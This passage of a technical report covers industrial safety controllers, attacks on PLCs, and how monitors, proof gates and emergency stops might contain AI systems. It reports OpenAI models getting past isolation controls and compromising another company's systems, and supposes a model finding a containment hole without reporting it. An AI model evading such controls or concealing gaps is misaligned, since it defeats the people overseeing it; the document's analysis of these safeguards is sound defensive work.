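- Send data out through a unidirectional gateway, a device that physically cannot pass data back in.
- Keep controllers in locked cabinets, control who may turn the keys, and audit the keys regularly.
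- Show operators an alarm whenever a key is in the programming position.

None of these requires a more reliable controller. They depend on the plant's own staff, whom the certifier of a mass-produced device never meets.

### Attacks reported in 2025 and 2026

No official report appears to confirm a second attack on a dedicated safety instrumented system. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the attackers' mistakes exposed Triton and companies do not always publish what they find.

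Attackers have, however, disabled protective logic in ordinary PLCs. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other agencies, describes attacks on American energy, water and local government sites. The attackers connected to internet-exposed PLCs, then copied and altered their programs. At one site, the new program kept the normal control logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also report that changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without warning the operators. The advisory lists ordinary controllers from three manufacturers and no safety controllers.

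These attackers apparently needed no special malware. They probably used the manufacturers' own engineering software, so their connections could look like authorised work, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). That piece summarises *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), an analysis of the group by Unit 42, the research arm of a security company.

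Another series of attacks began on 27 July 2026. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful method. This similarity is a common cause of failure like those described earlier, but in this case the attackers were looking for it.

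In August, the FBI's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that another campaign could cause safety incidents. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were using AI-generated scripts.

Attackers have also targeted energy sites in Europe. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. The team's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* also reports an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers there used a route that the team had not seen in any earlier incident.

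### Security levels

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 leaves protective measures against attacks to other standards, and the 2010 edition does much the same. For process plants, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 goes further by requiring a security risk assessment of the SIS and a design that can withstand the risks identified.

The main security standard for industrial control is the IEC 62443 series. Engineers divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. They then choose a target security level for each:

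| Security level | What it is meant to resist |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial control |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, knowledge of industrial control and high motivation |

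By these descriptions, a state institute that writes code for one model of safety controller belongs at level 4.

Security level 3 is unrelated to SIL 3, despite the similar names. A security level specifies a type of attacker and a set of required features, such as individual user accounts. It does not include a probability, so engineers cannot use it in the calculation at the start of this section. Bishop and others objected to SILs for software because a list of required measures does not show how well they work, and the same objection applies to security levels. But using security levels does at least make a plant's owner decide which attackers to prepare for.

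### Dividing the work between safety and security

IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, proposes a way to use the safety and security families of standards together. Security engineers first establish a "security environment", an area where countermeasures keep threats away from the safety equipment. Safety engineers then analyse the equipment inside it using their usual methods. Neither group's measures should undermine the other's, and the two groups have to resolve conflicts together.

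This arrangement is practical because each group can keep its own methods, and safety engineers do not have to guess the probability of an attack. Its weakness is that every PFDavg then depends on an assumption that the safety engineers do not test. In the example, they would report 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year and leave out the larger term. At the Saudi plant the attackers had broken through the security environment, so a PFDavg that assumed it was intact no longer described the system. TR 63069 is also only guidance, so a manufacturer or plant can claim to follow IEC 61508 without adopting it.

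### Integrated or separate safety systems

Engineers disagree about how far to separate the safety system from normal control. In an integrated design, the safety controllers are separate devices, but they share a network and often an engineering tool with the ordinary controllers. In a physically separate design, the safety system has its own network and workstations, and perhaps a different supplier.

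Supporters of integration argue that copying data between two unrelated systems introduces errors, and that operators benefit from seeing bypasses, diagnostic alarms and valve tests on their normal screens. A shared network can also be easier to monitor for intruders. An isolated system still needs program updates, which somebody may carry in on a USB stick. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, discovered in 2010, reached isolated equipment through removable drives.

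An accident usually requires both a dangerous process and a disabled safety function. The case for separating safety systems from control systems is that on a shared network, one stolen password or infected workstation may let an attacker cause both. Under the IEC 62443 series, safety equipment should have its own zone, physically or logically separated from other equipment. If it cannot be separated, the whole zone is treated as safety-related. The FBI is stricter and says safety systems should always be on isolated networks.

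The available cases favour separation, although there are few of them. The Triton attackers used a network path that physical separation would have removed. The PLC attacks of 2026 show the danger of putting control and protective logic on one device connected to the internet. Neither case is evidence against sending data out of a safety system. The main danger is that someone outside could change the system's logic. A one-way gateway and a properly managed key could guard against that while preserving much of the benefit of integration.

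Turning the key to the running position locks in whatever program the controller holds, including one an attacker has altered, so the FBI advises checking the program first.

Some protective devices have no software to attack. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, regardless of what any controller does. In the Norwegian results described earlier, relief valves failed about one in 45 tests. If a valve of that quality is large enough for the upset the attacker causes, it would prevent most explosions even with every electronic safety function disabled. It protects only against excess pressure, and the gas it releases may be dangerous.

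### Patches and certified versions

Security specialists want to install patches quickly because attackers can exploit a known flaw. Safety engineers prefer to leave a proven system alone, since a patch can introduce new faults and the certificate doesn't cover the patched controller until the certifier approves the new version.

Schneider Electric released a corrected controller version in June 2018, about ten months after the second Triton attack. In March 2022 the FBI warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use. Such delays are easy to understand at a plant that stops only once every four years, because a correction released at a random time would wait two years on average for the next shutdown.

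Installing patches while the plant runs can also leave it less protected. If each patch took the shutdown function in the example out of service for two hours, monthly patching would make the function unavailable for an extra 24 hours a year and raise its PFDavg from 3.5 × 10⁻³ to 6.2 × 10⁻³, unless something else protected the plant during those hours.

Manufacturers can reduce the conflict by putting network communication in a separate module, so that most security patches leave the certified safety logic unchanged. Owners can rely on isolation until the next shutdown, but the isolation must then work for years. For ordinary PLCs, the FBI's 2026 advisory recommends patching during planned downtime, with possible exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

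### Access control and emergency access

A password keeps unauthorized people out of a controller, but it can also delay an operator in an emergency. Many office systems lock an account after several failed attempts. On a control panel, the same rule could lock out an operator who mistypes under stress, or let an attacker deliberately lock out the whole shift. The IEC 62443 series therefore prohibits locking accounts that essential functions depend on, even temporarily.

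The attackers at the American water utilities used access control to lock the utilities out of their own PLCs. They changed the PLCs' network addresses and set new passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The harm depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand, which the FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise.

A sensible compromise is to make it easy to stop the equipment and hard to change the controller's logic. An emergency stop button needs no password, while a new program might require two people, a key and a visit to the cabinet. But easy stopping may also let an attacker who gets onto the site or the control network stop the plant. At most plants, that means lost production and the hazards of a restart. Where stopping is itself dangerous, an attacker can cause harm by triggering the safety function instead of disabling it.

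## AI inside and behind certified safety systems

The safety controllers described so far run fixed programs, so an engineer can find the instruction that makes a valve close. A neural network has no such instruction. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training process adjusts to fit examples. Manufacturers still want to use AI in and around safety systems, for instance to distinguish people from machinery in camera images. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, covers three cases:

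- AI carries out part of a safety function. For example, a network recognises a person in a camera image, and the robot stops.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls. For example, AI adjusts a reactor's temperature, and an ordinary trip cuts off the heat if it goes too high.
- AI helps engineers develop a safety function. For example, a language model drafts the program for a guard interlock.

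A gate that checks proofs before an AI's commands reach a machine would put the AI behind the safety system rather than inside it, because the checker contains no AI.

### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for building and reviewing class I technology, such as a simple formula whose coefficients an engineer chose and can explain. They are not enough for class II, but developers can close the gap with additional methods of design and testing. For class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

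One product can contain components of several classes. The software library that multiplies a network's numbers may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

TR 5469 also offers an example scheme of usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system |
| A2 | Assists within the safety system, for example with diagnostics, but makes no decisions |
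| B1, B2 | Used only during development |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it |

At levels A to C, developers can use class I technology under existing standards and class II technology with extra requirements, but there is no accepted way to use class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, because safety does not depend on the AI. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning in service.

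Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI controller runs a reactor closer to its temperature limit to increase output, and demands on the shutdown function rise from once every ten years to once a year. Accidents then become ten times as frequent, even though nobody has changed the safety function. An AI that kept the temperature steadier would make accidents less frequent.

Level D requires real separation. An AI agent that can log in to the safety system's engineering workstation is not at level D, because it could alter the safety program, as the Triton attackers tried to do.

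### The standards in December 2026

TR 5469 offers guidance, not requirements. It noted in 2024 that the established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and that some prohibited it. The third edition of IEC 61508 will change this. The IEC draft of part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft makes no provision for class III software.

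According to a note in the draft, a SIL can apply to hardware that runs software of any class, so a supplier could correctly claim a SIL for a computer's hardware even when the network running on it has none. The draft of the software part is less clear. The IEC clause that mentions classes II and III has no verb, so readers cannot tell from it whether the standard covers those classes.

Neither document is ready to use. Voting on part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue still lists the edition as in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. All three parts of TS 22440 were still in progress in May 2026, according to Belliardi (2026), *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, a presentation by the secretary of the responsible IEC committee. The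 first part will set requirements for the same three cases as TR 5469, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*.

Belliardi writes that learned software is difficult for safety engineers because its output can vary for the same input, incidents may be impossible to reproduce, and developers may have to retrain the whole model to correct one fault. Retraining sets back anyone who relies on testing, because the count of successful tests has to start again each time.

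### EU rules on learning safety components

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. The rule clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that is fixed after training.

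The EU's AI Act would have imposed a second set of rules on the same machines. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and removed most of this overlap, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. In principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery under the Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. For AI in other regulated products, KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

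A single set of rules is simpler for manufacturers, but the technical detail is missing. Unless TS 22440 appears soon, notified bodies will have to start assessing learning components without finished requirements for class II technology. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards are available.

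### AI that writes control programs

Language models already write programs for ordinary PLCs. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) summarises earlier results. In one system, feedback from a compiler, a grammar checker and a formal verification tool raised the success rate from 47 to 72 per cent. Another produced verifiable programs for 68 per cent of easy tasks and 42 per cent of medium ones, but it used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than the best current ones. A third made 98.6 per cent of the connections in its control diagrams correctly.

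Kersting and Benndorf built an assistant that can advise, write code, compile it and load it into a PLC. An engineer has to start the compilation and confirm the loading. The researchers demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts coloured metal discs. They gave it a list of the machine's signals, but the list did not include where the disc magazines were or which way the belt moved, so they had to explain both.

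None of these results covers certified safety functions, where such an error would be more serious. A program based on wrong assumptions about the machine can compile without errors. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same mistake, and the program would then pass them.

The new standards help somewhat with checking. IEC's draft definitions distinguish verifying a tool's output directly from verifying it with another tool, whose own errors then matter. Belliardi also lists a recently published specification, IEC TS 61508-3-2, on using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software. Ladkin, who objected that developers could claim to use formal methods while establishing very little, leads the team responsible for the specification.

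### A monitor, a backup and a switch

When AI controls the equipment, engineers can guard it with a trip that acts at a fixed limit. A more flexible arrangement is runtime assurance, often called the simplex pattern. It has four parts: an untrusted controller, a monitor, a backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch. They work in a repeating cycle:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
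2. The monitor reads the sensors and works out where the equipment could be by the next check.
3. It tests whether the backup could still bring the equipment to a safe state from there.
4. If so, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise it gives control to the backup.

The third step distinguishes this pattern from a simple limit. Suppose an AI drives a crane trolley towards a wall at 2 m/s. The AI can accelerate the trolley at 1 m/s², the backup can brake it at 1 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the AI accelerates for the whole interval. The trolley then travels 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s, and the backup needs another

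2.1² / (2 × 1) = 2.205 m

to stop it. The switch must therefore act if the wall is less than 2.41 m away. A fixed limit 1 m from the wall would be much too late at this speed, and far too cautious for a trolley creeping along at 0.2 m/s.

Checking less often requires a larger margin. If the monitor checked only once a second, the trolley could travel 2.5 m and reach 3 m/s before the next check. Braking would take another 4.5 m, so the switch would have to act 7 m from the wall.

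As with a light curtain, the margin also depends on the brake. If wear has reduced the brake's deceleration to 0.8 m/s² and the switch triggers braking at the last permitted moment, the trolley hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

TR 5469 describes several versions of this pattern. One limits the AI's output to a safe range instead of switching to a backup. If the range is too narrow, the AI merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour and serves no purpose. The monitor can itself use AI, but the developers then have to justify its independence from the main controller. Two networks trained on similar images might both fail to recognise the same person, just as independently written programs shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

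The pattern is attractive because nobody has to understand the untrusted controller. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version called Black-Box Simplex works even when the controller's internals are unavailable. The hard part is then designing the backup. This is simple for a trolley that only has to stop, but an aircraft needs a fail-operational backup that can keep it flying.

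### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used this pattern on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies that maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

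The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, but some saves are hard to dispute because the pilot had lost consciousness under high acceleration. The system intervenes as late as it safely can. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would have a reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them, much as machine operators bypass guards that obstruct their work.

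This is good evidence that the pattern can work in service, but the conditions are favourable. The hazard is the ground, which is mapped, and one type of manoeuvre usually avoids it. A monitor for an AI that runs a chemical plant would need to cover many more hazards, and the right recovery would differ between them.

Work with language models is at an earlier stage. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used one to control two heaters on a laboratory rig. The model proposes an action, a simulation predicts the result, and a validator checks it against the rules. If the validator rejects the action, the model gets the reasons and tries again. After a set number of failures, a conservative fallback program or a human operator takes over. The model controlled the temperature about as well as a conventional controller. In a real plant, all the attempts and the fallback's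 response would have to fit within the process safety time.

### What a command check needs to know

Some developers use a language model as the check itself, asking it whether a command is safe. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) proposes an "answerability audit", which first establishes whether the model has the information needed to decide.

For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" may be safe when a light curtain is clear and unsafe when somebody is blocking it. A model that sees only the command has no way to tell these cases apart. If it allows the command with probability q, its chance of allowing it in the safe state and also denying it in the unsafe one is

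q × (1 − q),

which is at most one quarter. A more capable model cannot do better without more information.

Taukoor and colleagues tested four small open models on 15 such pairs, drawn from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. They gave each model the command alone, then added the safety rules, and finally the state of the machine. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered correctly in both states.

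| | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Plain rule evaluator | not tested | not tested | 15 |

The three correct pairs without machine state were luck, because the model's input was identical for both states. Llama scored zero with the state included because it denied nearly every command.

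Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because 33 of the 50 cases in the full set were unsafe. Given only the commands, Mistral Small denied everything and scored 66 per cent, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34 per cent. Neither could tell safe cases from unsafe ones, and their ranking would have reversed if most cases had been safe.

To check that the models were using the machine state, Taukoor and colleagues also swapped the two states in each pair. Mistral Small reversed its answers correctly in 14 of the 15 pairs, so it was responding to the values, not just to the longer prompt.

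The rule evaluator is an ordinary program that applies the safety rules directly. Its perfect score was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers. The score confirms that the rules and the machine state were enough to decide every case, but it is not evidence that the rules would keep a real machine safe.

The test was small, and Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves. They did not run any commands on real or simulated equipment. Current frontier models are much stronger than the four tested and might well match the rule evaluator. But an ordinary interlock can apply rules this clear without a language model, and its sensors already supply the machine state.

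The danger is greatest when a model controls a machine with no safety check in between. Taukoor and colleagues cite a system in which a language model changes settings on a spray-coating machine this way. Its designers noted that a check could be added between the model and the controller.

### Judging the action instead of the diagnosis

An AI adviser can have all the information, identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. It might recognise that a reactor has lost cooling, then suggest a step that relies on a faulty flow meter or comes too late. ADMITBench, which Misra and colleagues released in August 2026, therefore evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

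The adviser has to submit a structured record containing the action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made, its level of authority and a fallback. The record then has to pass five gates:

1. It is complete and consistent.
2. Its evidence is valid for the plant's current state.
3. It reflects a correct understanding of the hazard.
4. The plant's procedures and the adviser's authority permit the action.
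5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

ADMITBench gives an overall score and a rank only to actions that pass all five gates, so an excellent diagnosis cannot make up for a forbidden action. An industrial permissive similarly prevents a machine from starting if any condition is unmet.

Under the authority rule, an adviser may be limited to making recommendations, allowed to propose actions for human approval, or allowed to act within fixed limits. An AI cannot gain more authority by arguing that the situation requires it. Holding, verifying and escalating all count as valid actions, and in one test case the adviser must refer the problem to someone else instead of intervening. A model can therefore report that it lacks information, which it has no proper way to do in tests that accept only "allow" or "deny".

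ADMITBench is a test method, not a safety device, and passing it does not authorise anyone to take the action on a real plant. Its verdicts also depend on a plant profile that people write. If the profile omits a hazard, a dangerous action can pass every gate. The first release includes only two profiles, for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues propose trying the method next on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, to see whether the same evaluation program works when many parts of a plant affect one another.

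## Does the case for interlocks carry over to proof-gated AI?

The argument from interlocks to proof-gated AI has seven premises:

1. Every dangerous action passes through a gate.
2. Refusing an action is safe, and the gate refuses quickly enough.
3. Engineers can specify the danger in terms of things the gate can measure or model.
4. The gate works when a dangerous request arrives.
5. People leave the gate in place.
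6. The gate withstands a requester that searches for its errors.
7. Outsiders can trust the gate's certificate.

The conclusion that a gated AI cannot cause the specified harm requires all seven premises to be true. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 48 per cent sure of that conclusion (0.9⁷). The weaker conclusion that gates make harm less likely can still hold if a premise is only partly true. For example, Britain's train protection system covers less than half the network but still removes much of the risk it addresses.

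The premises are also easier to satisfy for single-purpose machines than for general AI systems. A DNA synthesiser makes one kind of product, and a robot cell has a fence, a few motors and a short list of hazards. A general AI system can write software, persuade people and operate many kinds of equipment.

### Three designs

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the most general version of proof-gated AI, a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the model.

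*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) puts a "rule enforcement module" between the AI and the equipment. The module enforces human-written rules by replacing any command that breaks them with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing. In the paper's self-driving car, only the module's controller connects to the steering and brakes. The module decides each case by itself, so the AI does not have to supply a proof. The design is meant to hold against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. But the paper assumes that the AI runs on a separate device, that nobody physically attacks the hardware, and that people can write adequate rules.

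*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the most developed proof gate. An AI agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock. Before each use of a tool, such as making a payment, the agent must submit a proof that the action complies with a contract. The Airlock determines what must be proved, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

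Let C be the contract's constraints, and let D(s, s′) mean that the action can take the system from state s to state s′, including states along the way. The agent has to prove

D(s, s′) → C(s′)

for every s′, and for every starting state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see. The model must also allow at least one s′. Otherwise the agent could submit an action outside the model, and the statement would be true simply because the model predicts nothing.

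In one example, a travel agency's AI books a family's trip. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The AI tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address in a fraudulent email. Both attempts fail because no valid proof exists. The Airlock does not have to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud.

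Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every moment while the contract is active, whatever the agent requests. They also provide a version of the theory that the proof checker Lean can check. The full result, which extends to safety in the world and to every possible agent, rests on seven assumptions. Industrial systems have failed in similar ways:

| Assumption | A comparable industrial failure |
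|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | The Therac-25's software skipped a safety check on every 256th pass |
| The models include everything a tool can do | A shutdown valve closes more slowly than its designers assumed |
| A control routine keeps the system within the contract between requests | A worn brake no longer stops a machine in time |
| The gate's software runs as designed | The Triton attackers altered the firmware of safety controllers |
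| The gate's records match the world | Temporary wiring at Waterloo gave the interlocking false information about the points |
| The contract's constraints are enough for safety | At Warsaw, an interlock worked as specified and delayed an airliner's spoilers |
| The agent can act only through the gate | At Illiopolis, an operator opened an interlocked valve with an emergency air hose |

None of the assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, which is the design's main attraction. Engineers can assess the gate once and then use it with any agent. The worked examples involve payments, bookings and documents, so applying the design to machinery would also require models of motors, valves and chemicals.

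### 1. Every dangerous action passes through a gate

In a robot cell, the builder can wire the gate in series with the motor's power supply, like the contactors in a guard circuit, so that the robot can't move unless the gate lets power through. A single DNA synthesiser is just as easy to gate, but a terrorist can choose among all the synthesisers in the world. If 990 out of 1,000 had gates and misuse occurred at random, the gates would cover 99 per cent of it, but they would barely hinder someone who could find and use one of the other ten.

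The objection is much stronger for general AI, which can act through emails, other computers and people. Keeping such a system inside its boundary is already difficult. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got past isolation controls during a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) specifies a gate for high-risk AI actions but assumes that each installation sends every such action through it, because a specification cannot show that there is no other route.

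Tegmark and Omohundro would answer by also gating the chips and the factories that make them, so that uncertified AI could not run anywhere. They call for a global industry standard to achieve this. The strategy therefore depends on international agreement, and one of its main public funders has become less hopeful about such agreement.

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme backed by the British research agency ARIA. Its original aim, in early 2024, was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which verify its behaviour. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

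Progress in AI also changed the technical plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its search for a team to train specialised models because frontier models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million from that work into tools for modelling and verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though the first-phase projects continue.

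This change of course is evidence about politics and timing, not evidence that the gates fail technically. Open models weaken a gate on the AI itself, because anyone can run a copy without it, but a gate on a synthesiser still checks every order, whichever AI wrote it. The first premise is therefore realistic for a robot cell, achievable for synthesisers if nearly all manufacturers and countries take part, and false for general AI today.

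### 2. Refusal is safe and quick enough

Industrial experience supports this premise for equipment at rest. A synthesiser that refuses an order does nothing, and an hour's delay only loses time. A robot can usually stop. But an AI that balances a power grid has to make constant corrections, and the grid drifts whenever one is refused. The safe alternatives in Governable AI don't solve this problem, because somebody still has to find one that is safe at that moment.

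In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, a control routine runs repeatedly while the agent prepares its next request. The routine can wait, correct the system or shut the task down. Because the system keeps changing, each proof has to remain valid after a stated number of control steps.

Suppose an AI wants to heat a vessel that must stay below 180 °C. The action adds at most 3 °C, and the temperature can drift up by at most 0.5 °C in each one-second control step. If the last reading was 170 °C, the action is safe after n steps as long as

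170 + 0.5n + 3 < 180,

so n can be at most 13. The AI has 13 seconds to write the proof and have it checked. If it needs a minute, it can act only when the reading is below 147 °C. Slow proofs therefore do not make the gate less safe, but they make the AI less useful.

The control routine does the same job as the verified backup in runtime assurance and is just as hard to design. The second premise holds for machines that can wait or stop. For other equipment, it holds only if engineers can build a simple controller that keeps the equipment safe without the AI.

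OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central emergency stop that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In interlock terms, this is a trip, not a permissive. The delay is not unusual by industrial standards, since a 12-inch shutdown valve needs 6 to 24 seconds to operate.

However, process engineers also count the time it takes to detect a danger and decide what to do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they use the whole 30 minutes, the 35-second halt is about 2 per cent of the combined time, and a fast model can do a lot before it is stopped. But OpenAI's monitoring stops a job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's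 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

### 3. Engineers can specify the danger

Interlocks mostly depend on simple measurements such as pressure or speed, and railway signalling logic depends on yes-or-no facts. Many of the dangers people fear from AI cannot be described in these terms.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) gives the fullest statement of this objection. Proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the symbols to the world. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an estimate that software causes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions. Roughly half of these missions have failed, so on these figures perfect software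 would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed data about its starting state, and researchers have mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that such proofs would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

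A reply posted with Dickson's essay objects that the essay attacks an unnecessarily ambitious version of the proposal, in which a synthesiser needs a proof that a sequence is harmless to every human body. The synthesiser could instead have a proof that it cannot make certain known pathogens. A computer can answer that question exactly because it is about strings of letters.

The reply is right that the narrower question is manageable, but answering it also protects against less. A gate that rejects any order containing a stretch of 50 letters from a listed pathogen would accept a new virus that is not on the list. It might also accept 49-letter fragments that somebody could later join together. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves recommend starting with easier requirements, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials, and leaving ones such as "don't drive humanity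 extinct" for later.

Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help in time. That doubt no longer holds for finding proofs, because AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. This removes much of the effort that kept formal methods rare, and it weakens the argument that safety proofs must be impractical because few machines have them. But a proof about a virus or a power grid needs measurements, unlike a proof in pure mathematics. Ammann writes that as proof search improves, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people then have to examine carefully.

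Some requirements are hard to define formally even in simple contracts, such as whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", which can be a language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its answer as correct. The gate then reliably enforces that answer, even if it is wrong. The expert also needs the relevant facts. As the answerability audit showed, no model can judge whether a command is safe if that depends on machine data the model does not have.

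The third premise is well supported for robot cells, where the main hazards are moving parts near people. It holds for synthesisers with respect to known pathogens, but not harm in general. Nobody has a specification for general AI that covers the most serious dangers, although gates can still enforce narrower rules about payments, passwords or access to equipment.

### 4. The gate works when a dangerous request arrives

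Industrial experience applies most directly to the gate's hardware, because the gate still needs sensors and a device that physically cuts the power. In Norwegian offshore tests, valves failed more often than detectors, and a mathematical proof does not make a valve less likely to stick. In the earlier example of a sensor, logic and valve, even perfect logic would reduce the total PFDavg by less than 1 per cent.

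Proponents can answer that engineers already know how to deal with these failures by adding a second valve, testing both regularly and keeping records. Ciliberto and colleagues also recommend listing every assumption, along with the evidence for it and the party responsible if it fails. A payment company, for instance, might be responsible for enforcing a limit on charges. This is much like the safety lifecycle in industry, where each requirement needs an owner.

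The evidence for gates on AI agents is still thin. Wu and colleagues tested whether their gate could let one permission authorise two actions. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single permission, and exactly one action went through. By the testing formula given earlier, 100 successes show with 99 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one trial in 22 would fail. Wu and colleagues say their results do not show that the gate is ready for real use.

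OpenAI's containment resembles a safety function with very frequent proof tests. The company says its strongest models continually test the barriers around its training systems. If configuration errors opened one hole a year on average, a hole would stay open for about half an hour with hourly tests, compared with six months with yearly tests.

This improvement applies only to holes the tests can find. If the tests miss one hole in ten, and engineers rebuild the barriers once a year, a missed hole would be open about 5 per cent of the time. A later, more capable model might find it. Unlike a valve, a model trying to escape could also find a hole and not report it.

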